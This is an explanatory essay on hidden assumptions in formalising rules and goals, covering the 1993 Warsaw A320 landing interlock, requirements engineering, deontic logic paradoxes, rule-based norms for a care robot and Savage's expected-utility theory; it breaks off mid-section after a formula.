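# Hidden assumptions in turning rules and goals into mathematical models

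## From a rule or goal in words to a mathematical model

Formalisation is the translation of a rule or goal from words into a mathematical object, such as a formula, a computer program, a score or the statement of a theorem. Governments formalise a statute when they program a computer to apply it, and engineers formalise a safety rule when they build a controller that has to obey it. This step is usually unavoidable, because nobody can prove, compute or optimise anything about a goal that exists only as a sentence. But whoever writes the formula has to settle many questions that the sentence leaves open. They often do so without noticing, and the finished formula shows only the result. A hidden assumption is an unstated claim that must be true for the formal model to serve its purpose. If the claim is false, the model can fail at that purpose even when its mathematics is faultless.

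The landing of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 is a convenient first example because the rule involved is short. The devices that slow the aircraft should work when it is on the runway, and those that are dangerous in flight should not work before then.

### The landing at Warsaw

An airliner stops using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and greatly reduce their lift, so that the aircraft's weight comes down on its wheels. Thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forward. Because spoilers and reversers are dangerous in flight, the A320 had an interlock that kept them shut until the aircraft had landed. No sensor directly measures whether an aircraft has landed, so the designers used the load on the shock-absorbing struts of the main landing gear and the speed of the wheels, which sensors can measure.

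The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the exact conditions. Once the crew had selected them, the spoilers extended if both main struts were under compression, which took at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both main legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers depended on the strut condition alone. The wheel brakes had a separate test, which required the wheels to be turning. The report's technical description puts the threshold for that test at 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates, while its narrative puts it at 72 knots. The crew could not override the lock on spoilers and reversers.

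Crews that landed earlier had warned of windshear, an abrupt change of wind, so the crew flew the approach about 20 knots fast, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. According to the tower's figures, there was a headwind with a crosswind from the right. But a weather front was crossing the airfield, and at touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind component of 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot had banked right to counter the crosswind, so the right main wheels touched the wet runway first.

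| Seconds after first contact | Distance from start of runway | Ground speed | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main gear touches |
| 3 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose gear touches |
| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Crew selects full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main gear registers contact |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully up |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Full reverse thrust |
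| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | End of runway |

The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left gear registered. The aircraft struck an embankment 90 metres beyond the runway and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, reconstructed the forces to explain why both tests failed for so long. At 149 knots, the speed when the nose wheel came down, the wings were still holding up about 49.5 tonnes of a 59-tonne aircraft. That left 9.3 tonnes on the landing gear, but the two struts together needed about 12.6. Even with the wings level, the struts would have taken some four seconds to compress. The light load, worn tyres and standing water also made the tyres aquaplane, riding on a film of water without spinning up. The "or" in the spoiler condition therefore gave less protection than it seemed to, because excess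 lift could make both tests fail at once.

The interlock was only one of several factors in the accident. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, and said that the design and the gaps in the manual had affected the crew's actions. Leyman calculated that removing the delay alone would have cut the stopping distance from 3,160 to 2,745 metres, just inside the runway. Holding the excess speed to 20 knots would have cut it to 2,700 metres. He thought it was not useful to single out one cause.

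### Requirement, specification and domain assumptions

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who worked together at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed a scheme that locates the fault precisely. Zave, in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, traces it from a first paper in 1992 to Gunter, Gunter and colleagues (2000), in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*, who condensed it. It has three parts. The requirement, R, is what people want to be true in the world, stated in the world's own terms. The specification, S, is the formal statement against which engineers check the machine. The domain assumptions, K, are claims about how the world behaves whatever the machine does. The three should stand in this relation:

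K, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that R follows by logic from K and S together. (K and S must also be consistent with each other, since anything at all follows from a contradiction.)

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo to show why engineers cannot simply give the machine R. Here R is the owner's requirement that entries never exceed payments. The turnstile's computer receives signals for a coin and for a push on the barrier, and it can send signals to lock and unlock, but it has no signal for a visitor entering. A specification may mention only events that the machine shares with the world, may constrain only events that the machine controls, and may refer only to the past and present. To derive such a specification from R, the engineer needs K, which here includes the facts that each entry follows a push and that nobody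 can push a locked barrier. Engineers have to replace R in this way for every machine that acts on the world, and they rely on K to justify the replacement.

For the spoilers, let C stand for "the crew has selected them", D for "they extend", G for "the aircraft is on the runway", L for "both struts carry the load" and W for "both sets of wheels exceed 72 knots". Then:

- R: if C, then D exactly when G.
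- S: if C, then D exactly when L or W.
- K: G exactly when L or W.

Replacing "L or W" with G in S, as K permits, gives R. The derivation is correct, and for the reversers one only has to delete W.

In the fifth second of the landing, the crew had made its selection and the aircraft was rolling on its right main and nose wheels, so C and G were true, but L and W were both false. S therefore required the spoilers to stay down. They did, so the software met its specification, but R required them to rise. K includes the claim that an aircraft with loaded struts or fast wheels is on the ground, and also the converse, that an aircraft on the ground has loaded struts or fast wheels. K failed because the converse was false for nine seconds. Nothing at Warsaw contradicted the first claim, which protects against spoilers opening in flight.

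R describes what a pilot with 1,700 metres of wet runway left would want only if an aircraft on two of its three legs counts as "on the runway". If it doesn't count, G would be false and R would still hold formally. That reading has some support, because the flight recorder marks the left gear's touchdown when a strut switch closes, so nobody knows exactly when that tyre first touched the asphalt.

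K could have been made true by adding a speed limit. By Leyman's calculation, the logic works at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20 knots of excess and Airbus's allowed 15. An engineer could compare the stated limit with these manuals and see that Lufthansa's left a margin of three knots, which looks thin in gusty weather. The aircraft was roughly 29 knots fast at a height of 50 feet, just past the start of the runway. The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. Leyman understood from informal contacts that Airbus instead added logic to reduce lift at touchdown, which puts weight on the wheels sooner and so brings the original assumption closer to the truth.

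Daniel Jackson (2009), in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, uses the accident to argue that engineers should state critical properties in terms of the physical world. If they had written "on the ground" where they wrote about wheel signals, he suggests, someone might have examined the supposed equivalence of the two and found the flaw. In his account, which he calls simplified, the reversers depended on the wheels turning; in the official report they depended on the struts, but his argument still holds. The benefit is modest, because the machine will still need sensor readings, and stating R in physical terms only forces somebody to write K down.

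### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. For the A320, it means checking that the spoilers extend when, and only when, S requires it. A program can pass that check even if K is false. Validation is checking that the specification captures what was wanted. This includes checking that R is the right requirement, that K is true, and that R follows from K and S. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call the relation between K, S and R the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

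Only the last of those checks is a matter of logic. Philosophers call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The step from K and S to R at Warsaw was valid but unsound. A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, would have accepted it. To find out whether K is true, someone has to know about water, tyres and lift, or measure them. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, therefore bases confidence in a system on justified beliefs about both the system and its environment.

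*Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) gives the expert opinion, not based on a count, that failures from violated assumptions about the environment are far more common than failures from coding errors, and often more serious. Its example is the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was dependable there but failed catastrophically when engineers reused it in Ariane 5. An assumption can be true in the setting it was made for and false in another, which is one reason why even a mathematical proof about software does not establish that the software is dependable.

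### What every formalisation has to choose

The words "on the runway" don't specify a load or a speed, so someone had to choose them. Anyone who formalises a rule or goal makes similar choices: which quantities to include, where the system ends, how to measure, how to combine cases, what period to cover, and which formal language to use.

Jackson and Zave recommend first writing down the chosen quantities as a list of designations, each pairing a formal term with an informal description clear enough to identify what the term refers to. They warn that without this list, people drift between treating the requirement as being about a turnstile, about admitting visitors, or about the zoo's profits. Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, observe that machine learning practitioners typically start from a generic model, such as sorting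 cases into two classes, because it resembles the problem at hand. Some of the quantities then come from that model.

What counts as K depends on the system's boundary. In the turnstile example, Jackson and Zave ignore the delay on the electrical wire. If the delay mattered, the wire would become part of the environment and would need its own assumptions. The National Research Council committee adds that when a safety claim depends on how people act, those people are part of the system. The A320's interlock depended on pilots not landing much too fast, so the pilots and their manual were part of the system too.

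Measuring conditions introduces thresholds, here 6,300 kg and 72 knots, and combining them introduces "and" and "or", which can matter more than the numbers. According to Leyman, one main leg plus the nose gear is enough on the larger A330 and A340. At Warsaw, that condition would have been true three seconds after first contact.

It is easy to overlook the period of time a condition covers. According to the accident report, the A320's conditions for having landed concern only the present instant, but a designer could have required several seconds of continuous contact with the ground. Part of what a pilot means by "landed" is that the aircraft will not bounce and the crew will not open the throttles and go round again. No machine can test for future events, so any specification has to substitute a condition that can be tested in the present.

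Finally, a formal language may be unable to express what its user means. *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems* (Harel, Aßmann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a language whose only rules have the form "whenever condition C holds, do A". A user who wants "after event E, do A" has to imitate it with conditions, and a later reader may not see what those conditions were for.

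### How assumptions become hidden

Harel and colleagues define a hidden assumption as a property or behaviour that would naturally belong in a requirements document and that affects how a system is built, tested or used, but that people do not fully follow up because those it affects are unaware of it. They describe three cases. In the first, everybody knows the assumption but nobody has written it down. In the second, a programmer has written it down, but in code that the customer never reads. In the third, developers, engineers and users are all unaware of it despite working diligently. The definition is broad, since the second case includes assumptions that somebody has stated.

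The A320's operating manual described the braking conditions, so they were not hidden. The equivalence K may have been hidden in the strongest sense, but the accident report does not establish what Airbus's engineers had discussed.

Assumptions often go unnoticed because of the form of a model rather than anyone's carelessness. Harel and colleagues point out that a reviewer tends to check what is on a diagram, and little in it prompts a search for what is missing. If a program checks a condition in one place but not in another, a reader cannot tell whether the programmer thought the condition was always true there, thought it was irrelevant, or forgot it. A language may leave something unspecified, such as the order of two rules that both apply "after event E". Or it may settle the order implicitly, by running rules in the order they appear in the file, which not every reader will know. Using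 a constant, such as the 6,300 kg, involves an obvious assumption about its value and a less obvious one that the same value suits every case.

Unstated assumptions are not always harmful, since they help keep designs simple and cheap. For example, nobody documents that a kitchen gadget will not survive a furnace. An idealisation differs from an unstated assumption because it is a deliberate simplification that its author knows is false, so the author can at least say what it leaves out.

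Formalising can also reveal assumptions. Basin, Foster and colleagues (2025) report in *It Takes a Village* that this is common with network protocols, although they add that people rarely state all the requirements and environmental assumptions. After the Warsaw accident, Ladkin (1995) rewrote the manual's account of the brakes in a formal notation in *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*, and had to complete the description as well as translate it.

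Hidden assumptions need separating from two other faults of wording. Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, a system that uses language models to examine software requirements, draw the line with sets. For a requirement sentence R, let W(R) be every proposition that a competent software architect would have to assume or satisfy in order to implement it correctly, and E(R) the propositions that the sentence states. The hidden assumptions are the remainder:

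A(R) = W(R) \ E(R)

Ambiguous and vague terms appear in the text, whereas hidden assumptions do not. An ambiguous term has several conflicting readings, and a vague term is not precise enough. In the sentence "the spoilers shall extend promptly on landing", "promptly" is vague, and "landing" is ambiguous because it could mean either the first touch of a tyre or the settling of the aircraft's weight. The hidden assumption is that the weight will settle within a moment of the first touch.

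Singh and colleagues apply the definition loosely. One of their examples is "quickly", which they say hides a response time under 200 milliseconds, but this only makes a vague word precise. Their program first looks for ambiguous terms and returns the sentence unchanged if it finds none. It can therefore miss the assumptions that the definition picks out, which no word in the text signals.

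## A duty written as a logical formula

Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to formalise even a single duty, which is about as small as a rule can be. Deontic logic is the study of what follows from statements about what people must, may and must not do. Georg Henrik von Wright established it as a branch of symbolic logic in 1951, and a tidied version of his proposal, known as standard deontic logic, became the benchmark. This system has only one symbol of its own and a few rules, so we can find exactly where each assumption came in.

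### Standard deontic logic

If p is a statement that is true or false, such as "Jones pays his rent", then O(p) means that p ought to be true. Logicians define when O(p) is true using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. A world is ideal if everything that ought to be true in it is true. O(p) is true when p is true in every ideal world.

The remaining symbols come from ordinary logic: ¬p means "not p", p ∧ q means "p and q", p ∨ q means "p or q", and p → q means "if p, then q". The arrow is cruder than the English "if". It is false when p is true and q is false, and true otherwise. Logicians call it truth-functional because its truth depends only on whether p and q are true. If we read "if" as the arrow, "If Jones is on the Moon, he pays his rent" is true simply because Jones is not on the Moon.

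The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the full list of rules. Two of them matter most here:

- Closure under consequence: if q follows from p by logic, then O(q) follows from O(p). More generally, whatever follows from several obligations together is also obligatory.
- No conflicts: O(p) and O(¬p) are never both true.

Both rules follow from the definition. If p holds in all the ideal worlds, so does everything that p implies. The logic also assumes that there is at least one ideal world, so duties cannot conflict, because a conflict would make p both true and false in that world. A further rule makes every logical truth obligatory, so there would be obligations even in a universe with nobody in it. Few logicians defend that rule on its merits, but it is mathematically convenient.

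### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 Roderick Chisholm published a short story in four sentences, which Saint Croix and Thomason (2014), in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, reproduce almost unchanged. (Chisholm wrote about "a certain man", who has since become Jones.) In slightly plainer English, they are:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
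3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The third sentence is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which covers what someone should do after failing in some other duty. Duties to apologise, pay a fine or compensate someone are common examples. The four sentences are consistent and independent, meaning that none of them follows from the others. A faithful formalisation should preserve both properties.

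Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". The two conditional sentences can each have O outside the "if" or inside it, which gives these candidates:

| Sentence | Following the English | O outside both times | O inside both times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | O(g) | O(g) | O(g) |
| 2 | O(g → t) | O(g → t) | g → O(t) |
| 3 | ¬g → O(¬t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | ¬g → O(¬t) |
| 4 | ¬g | ¬g | ¬g |
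| Result | Contradiction | 3 follows from 1 | 2 follows from 4 |

In the version that follows the English, line 1 means that Jones goes in every ideal world, and line 2 means that he tells his neighbours in every ideal world where he goes. So he tells them in every ideal world, which is O(t). But ¬g is true by line 4, so line 3 gives O(¬t). Jones then both ought to tell them and ought not to tell them, which the rule against conflicts excludes.

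If O is outside the conditional in both lines 2 and 3, the contradiction disappears, but line 3 adds nothing. Jones goes in every ideal world, so ¬g is false there, and a conditional with a false first part is always true. O(¬g → ¬t) therefore follows from O(g) alone, but so does O(¬g → t), which represents the opposite of Chisholm's third sentence. If O is inside both conditionals, line 2 adds nothing, because g is false in the actual world. Putting O inside in line 2 and outside in line 3 makes both lines redundant.

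Translating Chisholm's English into the logic added at least four assumptions. First, "if" is truth-functional, which makes the second and third candidates redundant. Second, obligations are closed under consequence, which produces O(t) in the first candidate. Third, worlds are divided only into ideal and non-ideal. Staying at home quietly and staying at home after promising to come are both non-ideal, so the logic cannot rank one above the other, although the neighbours would. Fourth, the formulas leave out time, so O(g) holds in the same way before the neighbours need help and after it is too late.

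Deleting the rule against conflicts instead, while keeping the other rules, would make things worse. People sometimes make incompatible promises, and without the rule, one such conflict would make everything obligatory, including every crime. Suppose that O(t) and O(¬t) are both true, and let f be any statement. By closure, O(t) gives O(t ∨ f). Combining this with O(¬t) gives O(f).

### Letters and murders

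Two other puzzles help isolate closure under consequence. The simpler one is Alf Ross's, from 1941. If someone ought to post a letter, then by closure they ought to post it or burn it, because "I post it or burn it" follows from "I post it". Someone who burns the letter can then seemingly claim to have met one of their obligations.

The damage here is limited. The original duty to post the letter is still in force, and burning it still breaks that duty. Some defenders of closure add that the conclusion sounds wrong only because nobody who knew the stronger statement would bother to assert the weaker one. This seems a reasonable reply to Ross, but it does not help with James Forrester's puzzle of 1984, where closure leads to a contradiction:

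1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. Smith murders Jones.
4. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
5. If Smith murders Jones gently, he murders Jones.
6. So, by closure, Smith ought to murder Jones.

The last line contradicts the first. *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (Joaquin, 2023) gives a longer derivation that begins with "It is obligatory that if Smith murders Jones, he murders him gently" and moves the "obligatory" inside the conditional. Standard deontic logic does not allow this step, but the puzzle arises without it because the second line above is plausible on its own.

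Forrester suspected that closure was the problem. Without it, the step from line 4 to line 6 fails and the formal contradiction disappears. But Smith would still have a duty not to murder and a duty to murder gently, and nobody can fulfil both. Dropping closure also blocks useful inferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if I ought to visit Tom, and ought to give him a letter if I visit, it no longer follows in a logic without closure that I ought to give him the letter.

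A milder remedy is to limit when one may use closure. Van der Torre and Tan divide reasoning into two phases. One may combine obligations in the first phase and weaken them, for instance from "post it" to "post it or burn it", only in the second. This order blocks the argument that one conflict makes everything obligatory, because that argument has to weaken an obligation before combining it with another.

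### Repairs to the conditional

Almost all deontic logicians now agree that no combination of O and the truth-functional arrow properly expresses Chisholm's third sentence, but they disagree about what to add.

One popular answer is a new operator, O(q | p), meaning that q ought to be so given p. It is true when q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. This ranks worlds instead of just dividing them into ideal and non-ideal. In Jones's case, going and telling might rank first, staying at home without saying he is coming second, and saying he is coming but staying at home last. Then O(t | g) and O(¬t | ¬g) are both true, and the four sentences are consistent and independent.

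The drawback is that we can no longer derive actual duties from conditional ones. Jones ought to keep quiet given that he stays at home, and he does stay at home, but we can't conclude that he ought to keep quiet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes this as one half of a dilemma that van Eck posed in 1982. A conditional duty is hard to take seriously if meeting its condition never produces an actual duty, but if meeting the condition always produces one, the conflicts return. Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, observe that logicians have proposed two quite different conditional operators, each of which captures only part of what "ought" means.

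Others keep O as it is and replace the arrow with a stronger "if". *On Chisholm's paradox* (Mott, 1973) argues that the puzzle shows duties depend on the best world we can "get to" from this one, not on a perfect world. With one such "if", we consider the worlds most like ours in which the condition holds. This can make Chisholm's sentences consistent, and it lets us conclude that Jones ought to keep quiet. It also produces what philosophers call the pragmatic oddity. Suppose you promise to help a friend, you ought to apologise if you break the promise, and you break it. The logic then yields a duty to keep the promise and a duty to apologise, and joins them into a single duty to keep the promise and apologise for breaking it.

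Adding dates deals with that case. Say you make the promise on Monday, are due to help on Friday, and will see your friend on Saturday. On Monday you ought to help on Friday, and so you ought not to apologise on Saturday. If you still haven't helped by the end of Friday, it is too late to help, and you ought to apologise on Saturday. The two duties never apply at the same moment. In these logics a condition produces an actual duty only once it is settled, so Smith has no duty to murder gently as long as he can still refrain from murder.

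But some contrary-to-duty obligations do not depend on the order of events. The standard example is a set of rules for holiday cottages: there ought to be no dog; if there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign; if there is a dog, there ought to be a warning sign. If a cottage does have a dog, the rules all apply at once and the dog's presence is already settled, so the temporal logic again derives both that there ought to be a sign and that there ought not to be. Chisholm's own story also fits this logic poorly. Jones would presumably tell his neighbours he is coming before he sets off, when he could still go, so the duty to keep quiet would arise only after he had decided whether to tell them.

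A fourth approach treats the conditionals as defeasible, meaning that they normally hold but give way to contrary information. Daniel Bonevac proposed a logic of this kind in 1998. In it, Jones's duty to keep quiet, which rests on what he actually does, takes precedence over the duty to announce his visit, which rests on what he ought to do. The logic never derives the duty to announce, so the two don't conflict. The objection is that this blurs the difference between breaking a duty and having it overridden. If I miss lunch with you to take a choking child to hospital, something more important has overridden my duty to meet you. Defeasible rules seem right for that case but doubtful for Jones, because nothing more important came up to override his duty to visit.

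### Whether duties can be true

All of these logics treat "Jones ought to go" as true or false. Many philosophers have doubted this, particularly in the first decades of the subject. A command such as "Shut the door" is neither true nor false, and a norm may be more like a command than a description. If so, norms could have no logic, because logic studies how the truth of some statements guarantees the truth of others. Yet some norms plainly follow from others, and this conflict is known as Jørgensen's dilemma.

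A common response separates a norm from a statement about a norm. A traffic authority that declares "You may park here for one hour" creates a permission, while a passer-by who says the same words reports one, and the report can be true or false. Deontic logic could be limited to such reports, which helps but leaves open how a body of norms makes them true. For example, it leaves open whether regulations that require p and also require q thereby require p and q together. In standard deontic logic they do, simply because of how O is defined.

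Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, does not give norms a truth value. It represents each norm as a pair made up of a condition and what that condition makes obligatory. The user enters the facts, and the procedure returns the obligations they trigger. The user also chooses how obligations may combine, so this decision is at least visible. With the most basic rules, entering the fact that Jones stays at home returns "go" and "do not say you are coming". Adding a rule that lets one obligation trigger the next also returns "say you are coming", which brings back the contradiction.

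The drawback of this framework is that obligations exist only as outputs, so it is unclear how to use them inside larger statements. Ordinary sentences such as "She believes that murder is wrong" and "It is permissible to make this obligatory" have no obvious place in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the framework is hard to combine with logics of knowledge or action.

### Whether the puzzles are mistakes of translation

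Some philosophers blame the translation from English into the logic and find little wrong with the logic itself. Joaquin, following earlier work by Hector-Neri Castañeda, argues that when we talk about what a person ought to do, "ought" applies to an instruction ("Smith, don't murder Jones") and not to a description ("Smith does not murder Jones"). Forrester's premises apply it to descriptions, so on this view they are badly formed and the puzzle does not arise.

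This works less well for duties that don't obviously belong to anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a car whose doors ought to be closed, and whose warning light ought to come on if they are not. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation with the same structure as Chisholm's, but it isn't addressed to a person. One can always name a responsible owner or manufacturer, as Joaquin does for the claim that every car ought to have a licence. That looks strained for engineering requirements, which mostly specify what state a machine should be in.

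Saint Croix and Thomason have a different diagnosis, which I find more convincing for Chisholm's case than Joaquin's is for Forrester's.

They show that the problem remains even without an "if". Jones ought to help his neighbours, but he will not, so he ought to tell them that he isn't coming. In standard deontic logic, these two duties imply that Jones ought both to help them and to tell them that he isn't coming, which is plainly false.

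They argue that "ought" depends on which options the speaker treats as open, and that these options change during the argument. In their example, a card player twice chooses between a queen and a two. Choosing the queen both times pays $500, choosing it only the first time pays nothing, choosing it only the second time pays $250, and never choosing it pays $350. At the start, the player ought to choose the queen. After wrongly choosing the two, the player ought to choose the two again, because $350 is now the best result available. Nobody would combine these into one piece of advice, because they assume different options.

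A drawback of this account is that "if p, then q ought to be so" and "p" no longer entail "q ought to be so" while the set of open options stays fixed. The inference works only after someone has asserted p and so ruled out the options in which p is false. Saint Croix and Thomason conclude that Chisholm's puzzle has no single solution because it contains several problems. If they are right, the standard formalisation also assumed, without stating it, that "ought" refers to the same options in every line.

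### Norms as rules with exceptions

Engineers who need a machine to follow norms have mostly worked without an agreed logic of "ought". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses short rules with triggers, deadlines and exceptions, a form that also suits laws written as code. Developers list what the agent can sense and do, then work with lawyers, ethicists, users and others to turn broad principles into rules. Software checks the rules against each other. The developers then build the rules into the agent and verify a model of the agent against them. Under this method, they should cancel the project if any stage fails and cannot be fixed.

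The running example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It has three rules:

- R1: at meal time, inform the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case remind them later.
- R2: when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- R3: when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

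These rules avoid most of the formal machinery that caused problems in the Jones example. Each pairs a trigger with a response, much as input/output logic does, and states its timing and exceptions explicitly. The rules can still be faulty, and the checks cover four kinds of fault. One tool compares rules in pairs to find conflicts and redundancies. Another checks whether the whole set fails to prevent something harmful or rules out something the robot is meant to do.

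The first tool finds a conflict between R2 and R3. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. R2 requires a call within two minutes, but R3's ban on calling lasts longer than that. (The paper's prose gives the ban as three minutes, which makes the conflict rarer but doesn't remove it.) The suggested repair is to cut the ban to one minute, so that the robot can meet R2's deadline. But this weakens the protection for a user who refuses help when there is no fire, because R3 then allows the robot to call after a minute. An exception for fires would have removed the conflict without shortening the ban.

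The second tool finds that the robot can never call for help for an unconscious person. The rule bans calling whenever the user does not assent, which covers both someone who says no and someone who cannot speak. The repair applies the ban only if the user is also responsive, so the robot needs a way to find out, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. The tool could find this fault only because somebody had listed being able to help an unresponsive person as a function the robot must keep. The revised rule still treats any responsive user's lack of assent as a refusal worth respecting, which is a substantial assumption when the user has a cognitive impairment and has just fallen over.

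Verification catches errors in the design rather than in the rules. In one candidate design, the engineers had let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker produced a sequence of events in which the robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls, and calls for help after five minutes instead of four. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no formal criterion for when a rule's list of exceptions is long enough.

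## Rational choice written as expected utility

A list of exceptions to a duty can always be too short. Decision theorists avoid such lists by writing the norm "choose well when you don't know what will happen" as a single formula. Under this formula, a person should pick the act with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible results weighted by how likely each is. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) derived the formula from a few principles about preference. He also asked how much a person has to leave out of a decision before the formula is useful.

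### States, acts and consequences

In Savage's example, you are finishing an omelette, with five good eggs already in the bowl. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, will be wasted if you don't use it. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

A state is a description of every relevant aspect of the world. This example has two states, since the egg is either good or rotten. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. The table lists Savage's consequences, with made-up utilities in brackets.

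| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break into bowl | Six-egg omelette (100) | No omelette, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break into saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (95) | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (75) |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed (78) | Five-egg omelette (80) |

If P(s) is the probability of state s and U is utility, the expected utility of an act a is a sum over all the states:

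EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a(s))

If the egg has a 90% chance of being good, the bowl scores 90, the saucer 93 and throwing the egg away 78.2, so the saucer is the best choice. The bowl becomes the best choice once that chance exceeds 93.75%.

Savage started from preferences between acts, not from numbers like these. He laid down seven postulates about those preferences and proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses according to the formula, for some set of probabilities and some scale of utility. One postulate is that a person can rank all acts in a consistent order. Another formalises what he called the sure-thing principle. If a businessman would buy a property knowing that the Republicans will win the next election, and would also buy it knowing that the Democrats will, he should buy it even if he does not know who will win.

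These postulates add several assumptions to "choose well". The ranking postulate excludes people who find two options impossible to compare. Savage considered allowing for them, but guessed that this would prove unproductive. The theory also assumes that people never make mistakes in logic, so it can't represent someone who is unsure of a distant digit of π. Savage's formula uses the same probabilities for every act, so the choice must not affect which state occurs. A student deciding whether to revise can't treat "pass" and "fail" as the states, because revising makes a pass more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* instead defines expected utility with probabilities that depend on the option.

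A further postulate requires a consequence to have the same value whatever the state. Savage tests it on someone who is going to a picnic and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. Owning the suit is worth more if the picnic is near water, which seems to break the postulate. Savage answers that the consequences are experiences such as a refreshing swim, or sitting on a beach with a useless new racket, rather than owning the suit. This works, but the description of a consequence has to be extended whenever someone finds another circumstance that affects its value.

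Savage's 1954 postulates imply that utility has an upper and a lower limit, an assumption he had meant to leave out. He thought that utility probably has such limits, but he decided not to assume them formally because statisticians often work with penalties that have no limit, such as the square of an error, and he did not want his theory to contradict them. In a footnote to the second edition, he reports that he and Peter Fishburn later discovered this implication, "to my surprise".

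### Small worlds

If breaking the egg into the bowl spoils the omelette, you must decide what to eat instead. Savage deals with this by replacing the act with several longer ones, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". If you don't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, he doubles the number of states to cover both possibilities. In principle he can handle any complication this way, but only by treating a series of choices as a single choice of plan.

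Savage associates this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its limit, it requires a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of their life, in every state the world might be in, and choose a policy now. He calls this "utterly ridiculous" and says that nobody could even plan a picnic or play chess that way. The opposing proverb is "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Savage thinks people actually isolate a simple problem and look before they leap within it.

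He calls such a problem a small world, and the full problem the grand world. A small world ignores distinctions between states. If someone cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" completely describes a state of their world, but that description covers 2,048 states of the whole dozen. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses the proverbs to define a world as small if it is always feasible to look before you leap, and as large if there are bridges you cannot cross before you reach them.

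Small worlds simplify consequences too. Savage imagines a man called Jones choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The small world treats each choice as having a certain result, but in the grand world each result is an uncertain prospect. The convertible's value depends on whether Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he would regret buying either car if illness in the family left him short of money. Savage concluded that a true consequence is an idealisation that perhaps nothing ever closely approximates.

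He admitted that he could not state rules for choosing a small world, and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience.

### Splitting a state in two

The choice of small world can determine which option has the highest expected utility. *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (2013) describes a host who must choose whether to hold a party outdoors or indoors, and who can split the state "Rain" into "Downpour" and "Drizzle". In a version with made-up numbers, the host gives dry weather a 60% chance and rain 40%, then divides the 40% into 10% for a downpour and 30% for drizzle.

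| | Outdoors | Indoors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dry (60%) | 100 | 60 |
| Rain as one state (40%) | 0 | 70 |
| Expected utility with two states | 60 | 64 |
| Downpour (10%) | 0 | 70 |
| Drizzle (30%) | 60 | 70 |
| Expected utility with three states | 78 | 64 |

The host should hold the party indoors under the two-state model but outdoors under the three-state model, even though the forecast is the same in both. The host was picturing a downpour when they gave "outdoors in the rain" a value of 0, and so assumed that drizzle would be just as bad.

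For the coarse model to agree with the finer one, the value of each act in the coarse state has to equal its average value across the finer states:

U(a, s) = Σ P(sᵢ | s) × U(a, sᵢ)

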